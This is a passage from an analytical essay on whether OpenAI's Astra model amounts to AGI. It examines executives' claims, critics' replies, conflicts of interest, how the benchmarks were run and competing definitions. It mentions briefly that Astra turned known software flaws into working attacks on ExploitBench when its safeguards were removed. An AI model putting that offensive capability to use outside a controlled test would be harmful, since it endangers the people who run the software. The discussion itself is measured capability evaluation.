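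OpenAI's official account was more reserved than the company's president. At the launch it listed benchmark results and did not use the term AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Information Age reported that chief executive Sam Altman, shortly before the launch, called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" but suggested it was "sort of" here or at least close.

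Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, added no such qualifications. On 6 September he wrote on X that "AGI has arrived", and credited Astra. He had made a similar claim in March on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman defined AGI as an AI that could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. According to Fortune (2026), Huang then hedged, saying the company would not have to stay that valuable. His September post did not mention this definition. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, thinks Astra could build such a company in theory, but he says in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) that the idea remains hypothetical until someone does it.

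The AGI Society found that neither man had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. The Next Web says that Brockman used OpenAI's description of AGI as systems "generally smarter than humans". Even if he did, that phrase is not a test. In Information Age, Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, asked which humans the phrase refers to, what a system must be smarter at, and what tools it may use.

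### The replies

ARC Prize, whose games provided the most striking evidence for the claim, called Astra a step change but wrote that "we are not claiming that it is AGI". ARC Prize co-founder Mike Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence.

Gary Marcus answered Huang within hours. He complained of "no evidence and no definitions" and described the post as an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat", according to *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* by Forrester, a research and advisory company. Forrester agrees that Huang's claim sounded like marketing, but also criticises Marcus. It says Marcus helped develop the definition based on ten mental abilities, then switched to the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage, some of which look more like tests of superintelligence.

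The complaint about the tasks is fair, since a system could match an educated adult without writing a prize-winning book. But Marcus and Brundage agreed on their list in December 2024, ten months before Hendrycks and colleagues published the definition, so Marcus did not invent a harder standard in response to Astra. Critics can still fault him for choosing the more demanding of two existing standards, although no one has shown that Astra meets either.

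Roytburg mixes the same two standards. She presents the list as a practical version of the definition based on a well-educated adult, but it includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay, which hardly any such adult could do. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, told her that by this standard "we just absolutely have not achieved AGI". His example was moving his old iTunes playlists to Spotify, which GPT-5.6 managed only after he had supervised it for three hours. This is weak evidence about Astra, which is a different model.

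Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales said he would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. This is a testable forecast rather than evidence, because he gave Information Age no example. He also noted that ARC-AGI-3 measures the ability to adapt to new problems, which is only one part of human intelligence.

### Who has an interest in the answer

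Nvidia invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February 2026 and sold it the chips used to train Astra. Huang also promised in his post that another 400,000 chips were about to come into use. He was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas. Crusoe's head had called the town "the birthplace of AGI", and The Next Web reports that the company was raising about $3 billion at the time. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public, with a valuation of $852 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*.

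Critics have interests too. Marcus has publicly bet on AI falling short. ARC Prize's benchmarks attract more attention if people think they measure progress towards AGI, so its refusal to endorse the claim is more credible. These interests are a good reason to give more weight to results that other people can check, though they don't show that anyone is wrong.

### Which system produced the evidence

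"Astra" can refer to a model, the model with a particular harness, or a product sold to customers. ARC Prize's two scores, 62.7 and 99.9 per cent, came from the same model with different harnesses. OpenAI's launch table lists each model's highest result on each test at any reasoning setting. The best setting may differ between tests, so Astra's column may combine results from several settings. A judge who requires one unmodified system would want every test repeated at the same setting.

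Some of the abilities were also unavailable to ordinary customers. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but OpenAI ran that test without the released product's safeguards. The public version refuses to write such attacks.

The Navier–Stokes proof that OpenAI announced two days after Huang's post does not count towards the claim about Astra, because a different system found it. OpenAI does credit Astra with helping to improve a result on prime numbers. Mathematicians had known for over a decade that infinitely many pairs of primes lie at most 246 apart, and Julia Stadlmann had recently reduced the figure to 240. With Astra's help, OpenAI reduced it to 186.

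It also matters who ran each test. ARC Prize tested Astra on games that are not public, whereas OpenAI itself produced most of the Astra figures in its table. Some of the tests in that table are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat them.

OpenAI checked one result for contamination. Because Astra might have learnt about the old flaws in ExploitBench during training, the company built a new version from flaws that became known between June and August 2026. Astra's score fell from 100 to 39.0 per cent, but it still led its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score fell from 78.5 to 5.5 per cent. The new flaws may be harder to exploit, so the fall does not measure contamination exactly. But it shows that a perfect score on known problems can reveal little about performance on new ones.

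### Astra's scores on computer work

Brockman told Forlini that the "AGI era" could be said to begin with computer use, where a model operates a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard as a person does. He has wanted this since OpenAI's first days because it lets a model use programs it can't operate any other way. Four results from OpenAI's table are most relevant to computer use. The last column gives the best score listed for a Claude model.

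| Test | What the system has to do | Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0 | Use ordinary desktop programs | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam | Complete long professional tasks on a computer | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| AutomationBench | Carry out office processes that involve several programs | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Do technical work by typing commands | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |

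OpenAI gives no human score for any of the four tests, so 41.4 per cent on AutomationBench could be better or worse than an office worker would manage. The table shows that Astra beats the other models listed for these tests, but a claim of AGI needs a comparison with people.

The OSWorld 2.0 figure is also limited to tasks that work without an internet connection, and it includes partial credit. A system that met seven out of ten requirements in every task would score 70 per cent without finishing a single one. Astra's 72.6 per cent therefore does not mean that it completed nearly three quarters of the tasks, and an employer who needs finished work would want to know the share it completed.

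Astra was also faster than Sol, taking about 40 minutes per OSWorld task in OpenAI's simulations, compared with about 75. Ben Goertzel, who helped revive the term AGI, told Musser that Astra does nothing he couldn't do himself, but does it faster. He finds this useful, but thinks the system still lacks a creative spark.

### How large the advance was

The size of the improvement depends on the measure. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, Astra scored about eight times as high as Sol. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines the results of several tests, Astra scored 61.2 and Sol 60.9, according to OpenAI's own table. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest score in that comparison, 65.7. In a comment that OpenAI prints beside Astra's scientific results, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI speaks of the end of one era and the start of another, but the 0.3-point rise in the index doesn't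 reflect a change of that size.

Both impressions can be right, because Astra improved very unevenly. The table contains enough results to build two small indexes that disagree in the same way:

- Sol and Astra differ little on GPQA Diamond (science questions), BrowseComp (research on the web), LifeSciBench (biology) and DeepSWE (programming). The average gain is 1.1 points.
- They differ greatly on AutomationBench, Terminal-Bench 4.0, Terminal-Bench Science (scientific work by typed commands) and SRE-Bench (working out how a program functions without its source code). The average gain is 29.6 points.

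This is partly because Sol had already scored above 90 per cent on two of the tests in the first group, which left little room for improvement. That does not explain the other two, where Sol scored about 60 and 73 per cent. Astra seems to have advanced most at operating software and working through long technical tasks. This unevenness matters when judging generality, because a large gain in one kind of work does not show that a system has filled the gaps elsewhere.

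### The AGI Society's comparison

On 10 September the AGI Society, which promotes research on general intelligence, compared Astra's results with tests that researchers had proposed over several decades. The society started from the view that no test of AGI is generally accepted. The tests included the imitation game, the Lovelace test, the coffee test, the employment test and two less well-known ones. In the Piaget-MacGyver Room, a machine must solve problems built from a known set of objects, without knowing in advance what the problems will be. In the Robot Student Test, a robot must take university courses alongside human students.

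For both the imitation game and the Lovelace test, the comparison relies on "prior GPT evidence", meaning results from earlier models. A newer model may not do as well in the imitation game. GPT-4.5 passed when researchers told it to play a teenager who knew little. OpenAI has trained Astra to be more open with users about its abilities, which might make it worse at pretending to be human even if it is much better at everything else. Carrying over the Lovelace result is less risky, but that test is so easy for a large neural network that passing it is weak evidence of general intelligence.

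The AGI Society also notes that nobody has directly tested Astra on some of the proposed components of intelligence. Its list includes robots, driving and autonomous laboratory science, and Astra's screen-based results cannot replace tests of these abilities. The missing tests don't count as passes or failures, but they are a reason not to declare AGI confidently, because a claim of generality covers untested abilities too.

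### Four definitions, four findings

**Astra has not been shown to meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, and the evidence from real work suggests that it does not.** Nobody has compared Astra with workers across a representative set of occupations, and the tests in OpenAI's table lack human scores. The closest independent trials used tasks from Epoch AI's staff, and neither Astra nor the later GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard for employees. Tasks from a single research organisation cannot settle how Astra compares with workers in most of the economy, but the results make it hard to argue that it had already overtaken them in September.

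Financial markets offer a more indirect check. Adoption of AI may lag behind its abilities by years, but investors can react as soon as they expect faster growth. Halperin told Roytburg that each additional percentage point of expected growth should add roughly one point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors expected AI to produce growth of 10 per cent a year, real rates should be near 10 per cent. Real rates had risen by three or four points since 2021, partly because technology companies were spending so much on data centres, and Astra's release added little. This shows at most that investors did not expect an economic transformation. They may be wrong, and rates would also have barely moved if investors had already expected a model like Astra.

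In September ARC Prize described AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra comes closest to meeting this definition. Its efficiency on ARC-AGI-3 is strong evidence that it learns efficiently, but not that it can learn any skill, because those games belong to one family and Astra was less reliable on the text games of DiG-bench. Astra would fail the definition if there were even one ordinary skill that people pick up readily and it cannot. If Walsh finds his example, it will refute the claim under this definition.

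Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, told Musser that a truly intelligent system would have read far less than people have and would learn much better than they do. Astra cannot meet that condition, because it learnt from a vast amount of text before it played its first game. Chollet's formula is more lenient, since it deducts earlier learning only as far as it helps with the task. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how much Astra's training helped with these games.

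**Astra almost certainly does not meet Hendrycks and colleagues' definition.** No score for it on their ten abilities appears to have been published, but it would probably score well above GPT-5's total of 57. GPT-5 earned nothing for avoiding false statements, for example, and on one of OpenAI's internal tests Astra made such errors 4.2 per cent of the time, down from 12.2 per cent for Sol. The obstacle is long-term memory. In Codex, OpenAI's programming harness, Astra can keep notes and search earlier parts of a long session, but Hendrycks and colleagues would count these aids as workarounds.

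Brockman rejects that distinction. He told Stratechery that if the system learns and adapts as people would expect, whether its memories are stored in the model's own parameters or in a scratchpad is a detail. He added that notes had worked far better than seemed reasonable. A judge who agrees with him would give Astra some credit for memory, but the definition requires full marks in all ten abilities, and nobody has shown that Astra would get them.

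Astra has not met Hassabis's definition of AGI because it has not shown the originality he requires. Its bound on the gaps between primes improves a known type of result, and its solutions to Erdős problems, which Epoch AI reported later in the autumn, answered questions that a person had posed. Both are impressive, but neither is a breakthrough conjecture of Astra's own. Hassabis's definition also includes physical skill, and OpenAI's launch results include no test of it.

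A looser definition would not fully support Huang either. Blaise Agüera y Arcas dates AGI to the first large language models, and four academics wrote in *Nature* in February 2026 that it already existed. If they are right, Astra is an AGI, but so were several earlier models, and AGI did not arrive in September. Anyone who calls Astra the first AGI would have to name a threshold that it crosses and GPT-5.6 Sol does not. One candidate is learning unfamiliar games as efficiently as people do, though ARC Prize itself does not accept that as the threshold.
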